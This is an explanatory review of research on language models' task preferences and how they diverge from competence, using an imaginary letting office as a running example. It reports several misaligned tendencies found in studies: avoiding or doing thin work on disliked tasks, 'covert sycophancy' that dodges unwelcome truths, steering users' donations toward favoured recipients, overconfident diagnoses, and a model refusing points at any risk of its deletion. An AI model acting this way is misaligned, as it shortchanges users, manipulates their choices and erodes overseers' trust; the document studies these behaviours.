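# Gaps between what language models prefer to do and what they can do well

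## What does it mean for a model to prefer a task, and to be good at it?

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and offices now use them to draft letters, sort records, write code and answer customers. A model prefers one kind of work to another if, when offered both over many trials, it picks that kind more often. It also does some kinds of work better than others, and these may not be the kinds it prefers. The preference-competence gap is the mismatch, over a set of tasks, between the tasks' ranking by preference and their ranking by performance. *The Career Interests of Large Language Models* (Hua, Cheng and Zhu, 2024) was the first study to look for this gap, much as researchers on job fit look for it in people.

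### Where the choices and the abilities come from

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they run an enormous body of text through it and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The product is a base model, which only continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a base model continuing an instruction rather than following it. A base model asked for a letter to a tenant may well produce three more requests in the same style.

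Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. The developer first trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. The model then generates its own answers, a second model scores them, and the developer adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

What a model can do depends on both pre-training and post-training. If its pre-training data included little tenancy law, it has little knowledge of the subject to draw on, even if post-training has made it willing to help. But post-training also adds skill, and developers increasingly use it to improve ability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of the international scientific review of that name.

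What a model chooses probably has the same two origins. *The persona selection model*, a theory from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, starts from the fact that text is full of characters, so a program must learn to imitate them to predict text well. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant, without changing what kind of thing it is. If the theory is right, an assistant could inherit a distaste for filing from the many people who have written complaints about it.

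There is direct evidence of this layering for at least one tendency, sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with a user's mistaken claim. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares a base model with its post-trained version and looks for the attention heads (small components that carry information from one word to another) that drive the agreement. The two versions shared seven of the ten most influential heads early in the network and nine of the ten most influential late ones. But the strongest early heads had more than twice as much effect after post-training, so post-training had strengthened a mechanism that pre-training had already produced. It is not known whether preferences between tasks arise in the same way, because the largest study of those preferences had no base models to compare.

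### Preference

That study, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 models and defines preferences as "stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks". A disposition is a pattern in behaviour, whatever its cause. To see what "stable" adds, suppose a firm that manages rented flats repeatedly offers a model two jobs, writing a notice that explains the new recycling rules or putting 160 tenants' names in alphabetical order, with fresh wording each time. If the model mostly chooses the notice, it has a task preference for the notice, but if it chooses whichever job is listed first, it has only a position bias. Wang and colleagues found large position biases in several models and had to remove them statistically before they could rank anything.

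A model's preferences can also change with the character it plays. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., 2026) measured one model's choices with no character specified, then under prompts that assigned it various characters. With an "evil" character, the preference scores for the same tasks had a weak negative correlation with the default assistant's (−0.146). So "the model's preferences" is shorthand for the preferences of the default assistant that post-training sets up. A firm that gives its model a different character would have to measure its preferences again.

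A model's stated preferences can differ from its revealed preferences. A stated preference is what the model says it would choose, or how much it says it likes a task, when its answer has no consequences. For example, it might tick "like" beside "write notices to tenants" on a questionnaire without having to write any. A revealed preference is what the model chooses when it must then do the task it chose. *Social Priors* (2026), which takes its method from Wang and colleagues, shows the model two tasks with the instruction "Pick one task to complete". The model gives its choice on the first line and then has to do that task.

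A language model earns no wage and has no free time to lose, so Wang and colleagues treat the task itself as the stake in its choice. This is a small stake compared with a day's pay, but it ties the model's answer to something it goes on to do, which a questionnaire does not. An earlier study asked models what they would do at the controls of a runaway trolley and called the answers revealed preferences. Wang and colleagues reject that label because the models had no trolley and no reason to think they had one. Other researchers use the term more loosely. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) describe the stated–revealed gap as a mismatch between the values a model endorses and the choices it makes in context, which could include choices without consequences. Under the stricter usage, a model's answer to "which of these would you do if the manager asked?" is only a stated preference,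 however detailed the scenario.

Saying that a model prefers a task doesn't imply that it enjoys the task. Wang and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), who study AI welfare in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, consider it an open question whether current models have any welfare to protect. Anthropic draws a comparison with Hamlet, whose psychology people discuss sensibly without believing that he exists. The pattern in a model's choices predicts more than the pattern in water running downhill, which a sceptic might also call a "preference" on so thin a definition. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare possible recipients of donations two at a time, and separately to rank a list of them. The two orders agreed closely in every model (correlations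 of 0.91 to 0.92). "Preference" is the ordinary name for a pattern that holds across different ways of asking, and "likes" and "dislikes" are shorthand for the same thing.

### Competence, and other tendencies

Competence is how well a model does a task when it is properly set up and trying. Hua and colleagues define competence at a work task as the knowledge, skill and ability needed to complete it adequately. An employer can't observe these directly, only the results. For the list of tenants, competence is the share of lists that come out with every name in the right place, provided that the model has clear instructions, a spreadsheet if it needs one, and a chance to check its work. Researchers call this setup elicitation. Without it, a low score is little evidence that the model can't do the task. Similarly, a model that stops at the fortieth name might have been able to finish the list.

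"Competence" has other meanings in linguistics and psychology. Linguists use it for a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, as opposed to performance, which is what the speaker actually utters, including slips. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, reviews the debate over whether linguists can learn anything about competence in this sense from language models. That is a different question from whether a model can do a task well. In psychology, "competencies" is close in meaning to behavioural tendencies, and Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, avoid the term because they fear readers will take it to mean ability.

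Self-rated competence is a model's own rating of how well it can do a task. Hua and colleagues asked each model whether it had the knowledge, skills, and mental, sensory and physical abilities that a given job requires. These ratings can be wrong. For example, a model may give itself five out of five for adding up rent arrears and then get the total wrong.

Ability and preference together leave out much of what a model does at work. Task preference is one kind of propensity, which is any systematic tendency in behaviour, such as caution, flattery or guessing. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. In its workplace example, a system is very good at assigning staff to jobs to get the most done, but it tends to favour people of one sex or age when it hands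 out responsibility. Its allocations are therefore unfair or inefficient, and more skill at scheduling would not fix this.

The same paper gives the distinction a mathematical form. For an ability, the standard model of test scores makes the chance of success

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the item, a how sharply the item separates strong from weak, and σ an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability always helps. A propensity needs a ceiling as well as a floor, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

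P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range that suits the item, and A is a scaling factor that brings the peak up to 1. The example is a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 (worth $15 on average), and a one-in-a-hundred chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). A reckless chooser goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10, and both do worse on average than someone in between, who takes the even chance of $30. If u goes to infinity, there can never be too much of the tendency, so the second curve drops out and leaves the ordinary formula for ability.

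Regulators have also begun to distinguish what a model tends to do from what it can do. The European Union's code of practice for AI requires developers to examine propensities, such as a tendency to make things up, as well as capabilities, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

### Four cases

A model can like or dislike a task and be good or bad at it, which gives four combinations. The tasks below come from the imaginary letting office. The likes and dislikes follow leanings that Wang and colleagues report (towards explanation and troubleshooting, away from tedium and from recommending products and services), but the skill levels are invented.

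| | Does it well | Does it badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes it** | Explaining the new recycling rules to tenants. The work gets done, and well. | Diagnosing a boiler fault from a two-line email. The risk is overreach. |
| **Dislikes it** | Putting 160 tenants' names in alphabetical order. The risk is avoidance or thin work. | Recommending a local plumber. Someone else should do it, and the model will not compete for the job. |

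The boiler example, in which the model likes a task it does badly, is the more dangerous of the two mismatches because the failure looks like success. The model readily takes the job and writes a fluent diagnosis, and the tenant waits a week for a new part when the old one was never broken. Romero and colleagues include in their battery of tests one for ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give a view without the necessary information or to answer like an expert when one is not. A model can have this tendency without particularly liking the task, but liking it leads the model to take on more of the jobs where the tendency does harm.

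With the list of names, the firm loses good work. The model may summarize the tenants instead of sorting them, or sort the first forty and end with "and so on". The manager concludes that the model cannot sort and gives the list to a person, who spends an hour on something the model could have finished in seconds. The mistake may last because a model that is unwilling to do a task can look much like one that is unable to do it.

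A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, advises that every option in a test of propensity should be within the model's capabilities, because otherwise a choice may show only what the model is able to do. Taken strictly, this would rule out any task that a model likes but does badly, such as diagnosing the boiler. The advice is better read as excluding only options that are unavailable to the model, such as telephoning the tenant when it has no telephone. Diagnosing the boiler would then be allowed, because the model can choose to give a diagnosis even if it gives a bad one.

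### Where a preference can act

A gap between the tasks a model prefers and the tasks it does well is not harmful by itself. Suppose a letting office gives a model every invoice with a single instruction, to copy out the total, and a second program checks the figure. Even if invoices are the model's least preferred task, the firm has little reason to care. Preferences matter more when the manager hands the model the morning's inbox and says "deal with these". The model then decides what to do first and what can wait, how long to spend on each item, which requests to decline, and perhaps which jobs to suggest for itself next week. A preference can affect any of these decisions, but the evidence that it does is much stronger for some than for others.

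Wang and colleagues' clearest finding is that models' choices among tasks follow a pattern. They warn that a model in use might steer a conversation towards tasks it prefers, or put less effort into other tasks.

Effort is harder to assess. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and had other models judge the results blind. Adding a plea to do well reliably raised quality in 25 of the 28 pairings of model and task, so these models do not always give their best unprompted. Zhou and Ackerman then replaced the plea with a promise that a winning piece would bring about some outcome in the world. Work done for an outcome the model had ranked high won 51.2% of the decided comparisons against work done for one it had ranked low. This is no better than chance, so the incentive did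 not change the models' effort. The study did not test dislike of the task itself, which might affect effort differently from preferences over outcomes such as lives saved in one country or another.

The link is firmer for refusals and recommendations. In experiments by Slama and colleagues, all five models steered users' donations towards the recipients they preferred, and all five refused more often to give advice when the choice involved recipients they ranked low. But the models' accuracy on reading questions hardly changed depending on which of these recipients stood to gain from correct answers. Preference thus had much more effect on matters of judgement than on questions with a right answer. Applying these results to tasks is an inference, since the experiments tested preferences among charities. But a manager who asks a model which office jobs it should take over is also asking for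 a judgement, with no answer key to check it against.

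## How are a model's task preferences measured?

Researchers use four methods to measure which tasks a model prefers: rating scales, hypothetical choices between two options, choices that the model must then carry out, and "free time" in which it can do whatever it likes. The methods differ in the resources they require and in how much the model's answer affects what happens next. They can also give different results for the same model, so a claim such as "this model prefers writing to sorting" means little unless the method is stated.

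### Rating scales

The researcher describes a task and asks the model to rate how much it would like to do it, say from 1 to 5. Hua and colleagues' 60-item career questionnaire works this way. Rating 60 tasks takes only 60 questions, whereas comparing each task with every other takes 1,770. But the model never has to choose between tasks, so it can give a 4 to the recycling notice, the list of tenants and the boiler, and the researcher then can't rank them.

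The first check on a rating is to ask for it again, but the second prompt must change something, such as the order of the items or the direction of the scale. Some researchers set a model to return its most probable answer, so an identical prompt produces the same number every time, and this agreement is not evidence that the rating is reliable.

A stable rating can still be a poor guide to what the model does. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested self-reports against medical decisions. Each model estimated the probability that a patient had a disease and separately decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The researchers inferred from these decisions how heavily the model weighed a missed disease against a false alarm and against deferral, then asked the model to state the weights itself. For GPT-5 on its lowest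 reasoning setting, the stated weights matched 24% of its decisions and the fitted weights 82%. For Llama 4 Scout, the figures were 55% and 61%. The fitted weights had an advantage because they were derived from the same decisions they were tested on. But random guessing among the three options would match a third of decisions, so GPT-5's stated weights did worse than chance. Asking it about a particular patient instead of patients in general raised the match only to 28%. The study measured weights on medical errors rather than ratings of tasks, but both rely on the model's ability to put a number on its own priorities.

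### Hypothetical choices

Forcing the model to choose between two options prevents ties. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. The models had to answer only "A" or "B". The same format works for tasks. In either case the answer has no consequences, so the result is a stated preference.

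A forced choice produces a preference whether or not the model has one. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the answers were neutral. If the only options had been "A" and "B", the same models would have produced a complete ranking.

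The answer format also affects the measured preferences. An informal experiment offered GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 pairs drawn from twelve options, including writing a poem, designing a water filter, several dangerous requests and doing nothing. In one version, the models replied in free text and another model identified their choice. In the other, they had to return one of two permitted answers in a fixed structure. Whether each option rated above or below "do nothing" was the same in both formats and for both models, but the sizes of the ratings often differed, in some cases by more than sampling error could explain. This was partly because the models often refused to choose between two tasks they disliked when they could reply in free text, so that version gave little information about which task they disliked more. Free text may also have given the models more room to reason before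 choosing.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues used this design, in which the model has to start on whatever it picks, for three kinds of material: short and long versions of the same task, Quora-style questions, and professional assignments from GDPval, a collection of realistic office tasks. To save money, they cut off the office work after 300 tokens (word fragments). The models could not know this when they chose, so the choice was still not hypothetical.

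The short-and-long design controls for output length, the most likely confounder in measuring task preferences. A model that avoids sorting 160 names may dislike sorting, or it may only dislike long outputs. Wang and colleagues offered each model a choice between n and 2n items of the same task, from 5 against 10 up to 80 against 160. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing joke meanings for acronyms. If a model picks the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones at the same output length, length cannot explain the difference. The office assignments have no such control. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a real estate assignment may differ from an engineering one in many ways besides industry. Any of these differences could drive the choice.

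A model that must choose between two tasks may pick one without being inclined to do either. *Social Priors* therefore also lets the model opt out and sets the score for opting out at zero, so a positive score means the model would rather do the task than skip it. The study also varies who benefits from the task (a user, a third party, the model itself or nobody), which helps to distinguish liking the work from caring about the person who wants it done. It measures each choice by the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" as its first word, so a single run produces a figure such as 83%, where sampling would need dozens of runs. The drawback is that the model chooses before it has written any reasoning.

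Models may also notice that they are being tested. Wang and colleagues think this matters less here than in safety tests, because it is far from obvious which of two ordinary tasks a model should pick. That seems right for a choice between tasks involving acronyms and Roman numerals, but it is less convincing when one option looks more virtuous than the other.

### Free time

All three of these instruments confine the model to the researcher's list, while the free-time setting has no list. In twenty sessions, Wang and colleagues told each model to write about anything it wanted. In another twenty, they gave it a computer terminal, web access and up to ten turns to do whatever it liked. Other language models then labelled the themes and activities.

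Observing what a model does in its free time can turn up activities that no researcher would have thought to offer, but it is much less useful for ranking ordinary work. A model that never alphabetizes names in its free time may dislike alphabetizing, or may just have no names to sort, and the same goes for nearly everything a letting office does. Some of the weaker models also became confused by the tools and stopped early, so a short session is not reliable evidence that a model prefers to be idle. The labels also depend on the judgement of the labelling models, which chose their own terms and then merged similar ones.

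Wang and colleagues brought free time back into the paired comparisons by having a model write, for each free essay, a question that the essay would plausibly answer. They then paired twenty of these "leisure" questions with real questions from Quora under the choose-then-do rule, which gave the free activities a score on the same scale as the rest.

### From choices to scores

Paired choices need a statistical model to turn them into a ranking. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each task i a score β_i. Since many models favour whichever option comes first (or second), Wang and colleagues add a position term α:

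P(choose i when shown first) = σ(β_i − β_j + α),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula for ability. When i comes second, the position term works against it, and the probability is σ(β_i − β_j − α).

Suppose a model chooses the recycling notice over the list of tenants 90% of the time when the notice comes first, and 50% of the time when it comes second. To undo the curve, take the natural logarithm of the odds. Odds of 9 to 1 give ln 9 = 2.20, and even odds give 0. So

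β_i − β_j + α = 2.20 and β_i − β_j − α = 0,

and therefore β_i − β_j = α = 1.10. Without any position effect the model would choose the notice σ(1.10) = 75% of the time. The raw average of 90% and 50% is only 70%, which understates the preference. The reason is the shape of the curve, which flattens towards the top: coming first lifts the notice by 15 points, from 75% to 90%, while coming second costs it 25.

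To make the scores easier to read, researchers often convert them to the Elo scale used in chess by multiplying by 400/ln 10, or about 174. On this scale the notice leads by 191 points, whereas the uncorrected 70% would have given a lead of 147.

Position effects in real data can be far larger than in this example. On the office assignments, Llama 3.3 70B had a position term of 964 Elo points, so the odds were 257 to 1 that it would choose the first of two equally attractive tasks. The average size of the position term on these assignments was 101 points for models that reason before answering and 417 for the others.

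Wang and colleagues compared the first question in each category only with the first question in every other category, the second only with the second, and so on, which cut the number of comparisons per model from 18,000 to 900. The category averages are sound, but questions in different positions were never compared, even indirectly through other questions, so their relative scores depend on a statistical penalty that pulls all scores towards zero.

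An Elo lead also describes how often a model chooses one task over another, not how much more it likes that task. The informal experiment on GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 tested this by offering sequences of two tasks. If ratings measured liking, with "do nothing" as zero, the rating of a sequence should equal the sum of the ratings of its two tasks. The sums were clearly correlated with the actual ratings, but the fit was loose. Haiku rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. Two positive numbers cannot add up to a negative one, so a firm cannot work out a model's attitude to a full day's work by adding up the ratings of the jobs in it.

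### When a model always gives the same letter

Even with a position term, a model that answers "B" every time, whatever the options, looks perfectly indifferent between them, because the two equations give β_i − β_j = 0. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging has the same result. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) compares this to a pupil who always ticks the first box. The examiner has swapped the boxes on half the papers, and so credits the pupil with balanced judgement.

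Researchers had nine models answer each of 18 dilemmas 40 times, 20 with the options in one order and 20 with the order swapped. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, which means it chose a different option when the order changed. Claude Fable 5 usually changed its letter when the options were swapped, so it stayed with the same option 93% of the time. In the default set-up, where models answered through a command-line program, Opus gave the same majority letter in both orders on 61% of the dilemmas. That fell to 39% when the researchers queried it directly, and to 22% when they also let it reason first.

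Mazeika and colleagues interpret the same behaviour differently, as a way of expressing indifference when the format does not allow it. In their best example, GPT-4o chose between a car and $3,000 and answered "A" whichever option came first. It always took the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and always took the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Across many models, averaging over both orders also made the fitted scores better at predicting new choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, likewise found position bias concentrated where two options were close in value. A Bradley–Terry model with a position term predicts this pattern. A position term of 1.10 turns an even choice into 75% or 25%, depending on the order, but moves a 99% preference only to 97% or 99.7%.

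Both readings can be correct, for different models. GPT-4o's fixed "A" appears between two clear preferences, where we would expect indifference. When a model chooses the same letter on most questions but stops once it can reason, that looks more like a failure to consider the options. Both patterns can produce an average of 50%, so a study should report how often each model repeats its letter when the options are swapped, as Won and colleagues recommend, and not only the corrected scores.

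### Cycles and predictions

A ranking also assumes that the choices fit into one order. The standard check is for transitivity, and it counts how often a model chooses A over B, B over C, and yet C over A. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples. Mazeika and colleagues found that the rate dropped below 1% in their largest models. Wang and colleagues also found fewer cycles in more capable models when the models had to answer the questions they chose (a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles).

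Position bias complicates this result, since a model that always picks the first task will produce cycles when the order is random. After Wang and colleagues removed the models with the strongest bias, the correlation for questions weakened slightly, to −0.60, but the one for office assignments shrank to −0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. They prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for describing behaviour, but the weak filtered correlation is a better guide to whether a model has a settled order of preference among office tasks.

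*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) argues against the usual treatment of the remaining cycles as noise around a single order. If each item has one score and the noise is independent, choices must satisfy a stricter rule. For example, a model that chooses the notice over the list 70% of the time, and the list over recommending a plumber 60% of the time, must choose the notice over the plumber at least 70% of the time. Seven language models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and the order of the options were held fixed. A mixture of several consistent orders, with the model using one of them for each answer, often predicted new choices better than a single order did.

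Chawla and colleagues suggest that the orders reflect the many people whose writing and judgements went into training, but their own data give some reason to doubt this. They included comparisons of the populations of American cities, where only one order is correct, and the best fit for one small model, OLMo 3 7B, was a mixture of nearly five orders. Those can hardly be five systems of values, and some of the structure may come from patchy knowledge or from shortcuts that apply only to some pairs. Either way, one Elo table may average over several patterns of choice, while a manager who assigns a single job gets only one of them.

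Held-out prediction is a more demanding check than counting cycles. The researcher sets some choices aside, fits the scores to the rest, and tests how well the scores predict the choices set aside. Zhou and Ackerman required at least 85% accuracy before using a set of scores, and all 28 of their sets passed. Yet those scores did not predict how hard the models would work. Success on held-out choices shows that the scores describe answers to that kind of question, but researchers need a separate test to find out whether they predict anything else.

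A simpler check is to change the wording of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues translated theirs into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, replaced the option labels "A" and "B" with others, and placed them inside long software logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, each model's rankings stayed highly correlated across these changes. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on one particular wording, at least for those two models and for questions about states of the world.

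### Utility fitting and the case against it

Mazeika and colleagues drew a larger conclusion from such results. A *utility function* assigns each option a number so that the chooser always prefers the higher number, and one exists only if the preferences are complete and free of cycles. They fitted a relative of the Bradley–Terry model, due to the psychologist Thurstone, in which each option x has an average utility μ_x and a spread s_x:

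P(choose x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(s_x² + s_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The spread allows some options to draw steadier choices than others. Since 500 events make 124,750 pairs, a program picked the most informative comparisons as it went along. The larger the model, the better the fitted utilities predicted its choices, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that large models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

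Some evidence from inside the models supports these measurements. Researchers could predict a model's fitted utilities from its internal activity as it read a description of an event. Gilg and colleagues found a direction in the internal states of a Gemma model that tracks preference. They added it to the model's activity on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. Depending on the strength and sign of the change, the model chose the first task from about 1% to about 99% of the time. The choices thus have an identifiable internal cause and are not produced afresh by each prompt.

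Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, are more sceptical. They argue that a chooser with real preferences should give up a little to avoid a small harm and more to avoid a large one. They told eight models to pick 1, 2 or 3 and to maximize their points, with each number worth that many points. In five versions of the test, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as reduced computing power or deletion, with a severity from 0 to 10. In the sixth, there was no penalty, and picking 2 earned free time. Of the 48 combinations of model and version, only 5 showed what they count as a meaningful trade-off, and 26 showed none. Claude Opus 4.1 took the three points regardless of most penalties but refused them at any risk of deletion, which looks more like a fixed rule than a trade-off.

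The prompt gives the model the goal of maximizing points, so a model that always picks 3 may just be following instructions. The classification is also strict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always taking the points to never taking them as restrictions on its capabilities grew, but this counts as a "weak" trade-off because the change was not smooth enough. The penalties were also imaginary, so the game measures stated preferences.

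The objection still counts against the stronger reading of utility fitting, because a model can rank 500 events without cycles and yet be insensitive to how much of each is at stake. The order is often enough for assigning work. But to find out how many names a model will sort before it starts to cut corners, researchers have to vary the amounts directly, as Wang and colleagues did with short and long tasks.

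### Do stated and revealed preferences differ?

Several studies report that language models, like people, often say they prefer one thing and choose another. For the same models and values, a researcher could report a large gap, a small one or none, depending on how the questions are asked. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values twice for each model, once from abstract comparisons and once from choices in detailed dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to answer every question, its two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. When it could decline in the abstract comparisons, which removed its weakest preferences from the ranking, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When models could also decline in the dilemmas, so few clear choices remained that many correlations fell to zero or below.

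Under Wang and colleagues' stricter definition, the dilemmas measure only another kind of stated preference, as do the trolley scenarios in *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025). The diagnoses studied by Yamin and colleagues come closer to a real test because making the decision is the work. But none of these studies made the comparison an employer would want, by first asking a model about a set of jobs in a questionnaire and then having it choose among the same jobs and carry out its choices.

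A mismatch can also arise because choices contain mistakes. Suppose a model always prefers the notice to the list, but on one trial in five pays no attention and answers at random. It will choose the notice 90% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry fit will report a moderate lead of 382 Elo points where the preference is in fact absolute. The remedy is to estimate the lapses together with the scores:

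P(choose i) = ε/2 + (1 − ε) · σ(β_i − β_j),

where ε is the share of random answers. One pair of tasks cannot separate the two, because a mild preference and a strong one with lapses look alike. Many pairs can, since lapses put the same ceiling on all of them.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, apply this idea to games about sharing money and protecting an environment. Besides lapses, they account for imprecise choices, a tendency to repeat the last move and a failure to plan ahead. They also gave the same three models 15 short choice tests, ten established and five new, of concern for other people and for the environment. The models gave a partner's earnings about as much weight as their own in the tests, but in the games they cared almost entirely about their own, even after the correction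 for mistakes. Preferences fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others, so the models were not behaving at random, and the short tests had measured something other than the preferences that guided choices in the games.

Abels and colleagues also tested their method by instructing models to hold particular preferences and then trying to recover those preferences from the models' choices. Overall, the estimates followed the instructions closely, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.92, but individual estimates could be far off. For models told to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment should have been 1. It was 0.99 in a game about averting a shared loss, but 0.42 in a game about harvesting a shared resource.

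## Which kinds of work do models prefer, and why?

When language models can choose their work, they tend to pick explanations, technical jobs and reflective writing. They tend to avoid repetitive lists, product recommendations and questions with an unwelcome answer. They avoid harmful requests most consistently. Most of the evidence comes from three experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which models chose tasks and then did them, and from the task rankings that Anthropic publishes for some Claude models. This is good evidence of what models choose but much weaker evidence of their reasons for choosing it.

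Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers. The weakest was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and the strongest were OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the material was in English, so the results may not hold in other languages.

### Tedious lists

In the first experiment, each model chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Three tasks were mechanical: converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, alphabetizing words, and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, one-sentence metaphors, and joke expansions of acronyms. Each model made 150 choices per task.

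To compare the tasks at equal length, Wang and colleagues fitted a curve for each model and task,

P(choose the shorter version) = σ(a + b · log₂ T),

where T is the average length of the shorter version in tokens, including any reasoning, σ is the same S-shaped curve as before, and a and b are the numbers that best fit the model's choices. They averaged the height of this curve over the model's usual range of lengths, then subtracted the creative average from the tedious one. A model that picks the short version 70% of the time for tedious tasks and 50% of the time for creative ones has a gap of 0.20.

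Models usually picked the short version more often when the task was tedious, and this difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the difference correlated at 0.83 with a general index of capability. Among the nine that never do, the correlation was 0.58, which could be due to chance in so small a group (p = 0.10). Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with six other measures, including release date and a test of graduate-level science. The correlations stayed positive but varied in size, from 0.50 to 0.90 in the first group and from 0.32 to 0.78 in the second.

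The more capable reasoning models chose shorter tedious lists but longer creative ones, and more capable models used more tools when they had free time, so general laziness does not explain the trend. Among models that do not reason before answering, the change was mainly in the tedious lists.

However, the mechanical tasks also differ from the creative ones in having right answers. A model that got each Roman numeral right 99% of the time would have a 45% chance of producing a perfect list of 80, but only a 20% chance of producing a perfect list of 160. If it tended to choose tasks it could finish without a mistake, it would pick short lists of numerals. It would have no such reason to pick short lists of metaphors, which can be dull but not wrong in the same way. In this experiment, that model would look averse to tedium. The prompt also told models not to show their working, which makes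 mistakes more likely for those that do not reason first.

One argument against this is that more capable models make fewer mistakes, so they should have had smaller gaps. But they might also be better at anticipating mistakes, and the experiment cannot rule that out. Testing a task such as copying the same word 160 times would help, because it is tedious but carries almost no risk of error.

### Questions

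For the second experiment, Wang and colleagues hand-picked 180 questions from Quora, 20 in each of nine categories. They added the 20 "leisure" questions derived from the models' free essays. For example, an essay on fungi became a question about why scientists are only now discovering so much about them.

Nearly every model ranked the leisure questions first, often by hundreds of Elo points. Explanations of concepts came next, followed by troubleshooting. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgements scored well below zero in all 20 models. The top and bottom categories were typically more than 600 points apart, so a model would choose the top one over the bottom one about 97% of the time.

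"Leisure" is a slightly misleading name, because the model still has to answer somebody's question. The models favour reflective subjects. Of the 400 free essays, the labelling model described 336 as contemplative, and the most common themes were memory and attention. This preference might again come from avoiding mistakes, since reflective questions have few wrong answers. Avoiding mistakes cannot explain the whole order, though, because the models ranked explanations and diagnosing computer faults next, and both are easy to get wrong.

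To find out which properties of a question matter, the researchers expanded the set to 514 questions and had the models label each one on 15 features, such as how well written it was and how much expertise it required. They then estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. The table shows four of these effects as the chance that a model would choose a question with the feature over an otherwise similar question without it.

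| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 | 76% |
| High risk that an answer does harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene language or content | −463 | 7% |

Models also preferred well-written questions and, less strongly, questions from people who seemed to know the subject. They liked questions in a distressed tone, so they were not simply avoiding emotional difficulty.

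Wang and colleagues call the aversion to unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy". Earlier models flattered their users openly. They suggest that developers may have trained away the flattery but left the underlying tendency, so that newer models avoid a question altogether when the honest answer would disappoint. This is plausible, but the experiment forces a model to drop one question in every pair, so it doesn't show that the model would evade the awkward question if a user asked nothing else. An assistant asked only whether a tenant's complaint about the neighbours has any chance of success, for example, has no other question to choose instead. The finding matters more when a manager hands over a whole inbox and lets the model decide what to answer first.

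The figure of −310 also depends on who labels the questions. The main analysis compares each model's choices with its own labels, and whatever leads a model to label a question as awkward may also lead it to avoid that question. Using the majority label of all 20 models instead gave an effect in the same direction. However, effect sizes under the two methods correlated at only 0.64, and they differed most for obscene questions and unwelcome truths. The conclusion that models avoid such questions is safe, but comparisons of the size of this effect with others are less reliable.

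### Office jobs

The third experiment compared 720 pairs of assignments from GDPval, using 20 assignments from each of nine sectors of the economy. Professional, scientific and technical services scored highest and real estate lowest. Retail and finance also had negative scores, while manufacturing and health care were close to zero. The imaginary letting office is in real estate, the sector models like least, but the sector's score doesn't show how much they like any particular job in the office.

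Some of these assignments come with files, such as spreadsheets, which the models could not see when they chose. Wang and colleagues told the models to judge by the description alone. If real estate assignments rely more on attached files than engineering ones do, a model that avoids jobs with missing information would seem to dislike real estate. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

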